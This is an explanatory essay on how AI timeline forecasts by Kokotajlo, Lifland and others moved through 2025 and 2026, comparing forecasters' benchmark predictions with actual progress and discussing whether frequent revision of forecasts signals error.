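AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives its authors' median forecasts for when AI will match top experts. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, and 2027 from the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035 in the same period because of errors in the AI 2027 model, METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, and early results from the new model.

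Newspapers reported these changes badly. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The Guardian and several other papers compared 2027, the year the forecasters had once thought most likely, with a later figure from the new model that was a different kind of estimate. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by less than three years since AI 2027.

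In 2026 both forecasters moved earlier. The table shows their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point for this table |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | METR's horizon was doubling faster than they had thought |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding uplift and revenue |
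| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November entries follow from their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, since such a system has to be an Automated Coder first. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the somewhat more demanding superhuman coder was 2030. Lifland's forecast then moved about two years later and then two years earlier, so it was near 2030 again in August 2026.

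Between January and August, both medians moved about two years earlier. The time left until Kokotajlo's median date fell from nearly four years to 15 months, and the time until Lifland's fell from about six years to less than three and a half. The most important change in April was to their estimates of the doubling time of METR's horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation.

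Part of the later movement may come from a change in the question. In August, the forecasters agreed to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of them had assumed this before, so a forecaster's median could move earlier just because they stopped allowing for government intervention.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. A good rule of thumb would have been that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

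Many of the misses were large. In 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so some 28 years sooner.

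Todd attributes the errors in the personal forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also didn't fully appreciate how benchmark scores rise. If an advance takes a score from 2% to 4%, a similar advance starting from 10% should be expected to double the score to 20%, not add two points to reach 12%.

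But the groups' misses are not independent. Many probably depended on whether the faster trend would continue, and if it had stopped, some of the same forecasts would have been too high. In early 2025 some people did expect too much progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached about two hours, and Greenblatt then gave lower odds to fully automated AI research before 2028. Forecasters in another survey expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%.

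Whether forecasters were too cautious or too optimistic seems to depend more on what they were forecasting. They have mostly been too cautious about tests with checkable answers, and about right or too optimistic about AI's effects on work. Most of the panel correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, while AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping researchers. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July.

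Building a large program alone belongs partly to each group. For a translation like Bun's, with a full set of tests, the record suggests that the dates in expert surveys will prove too late. Replacing the people who decide what a new system should do is more like the tasks in the forecasts about work, so experts' errors about mathematics don't justify moving every date earlier. For example, today's agents could probably build a demonstration of the payment-processing website from the 2023 survey, but a business would need to trust the site with its customers' money.

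### Is frequent revision a fault?

A forecaster who knows they will predict an earlier date next month should predict that earlier date now. So good forecasts can change often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change.

Large changes are also normal. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to just under 30%. If forecasts are accurate on average, a probability of 15% can later reach 30% up to half the time. If it did so 60% of the time, the event would occur in 30% of those cases, or 18% of all cases, which is more than the original 15%. So a single doubling isn't a sign of carelessness.

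Several changes in the same direction are more suspicious than a single change. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for coding moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, but three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Their dates for top-expert AI had also moved later in 2025. A median can move later without any bad news. If the chance of a breakthrough is always 10% a year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later with every year that passes without one.

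Mowshowitz thinks many people should have made their November revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. If so, the change was predictable, which is a fault in a forecast. Tadepalli thinks people reacted too strongly to METR's report and calls their updates suspiciously asymmetric. Both could be right about different people. Cotra's experience in the spring supports Tadepalli's warning, because the first forecast was too low and the quick correction went too far.

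Regular updates at least make such mistakes visible. FutureSearch points out that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and rarely update the ones they do make, so nobody can tell whether their judgement is improving. The AI Futures Project publishes its old median dates and its reasons for changing them. Readers can see from this record how far the project's dates can move in a year, though not whether its current dates are right.
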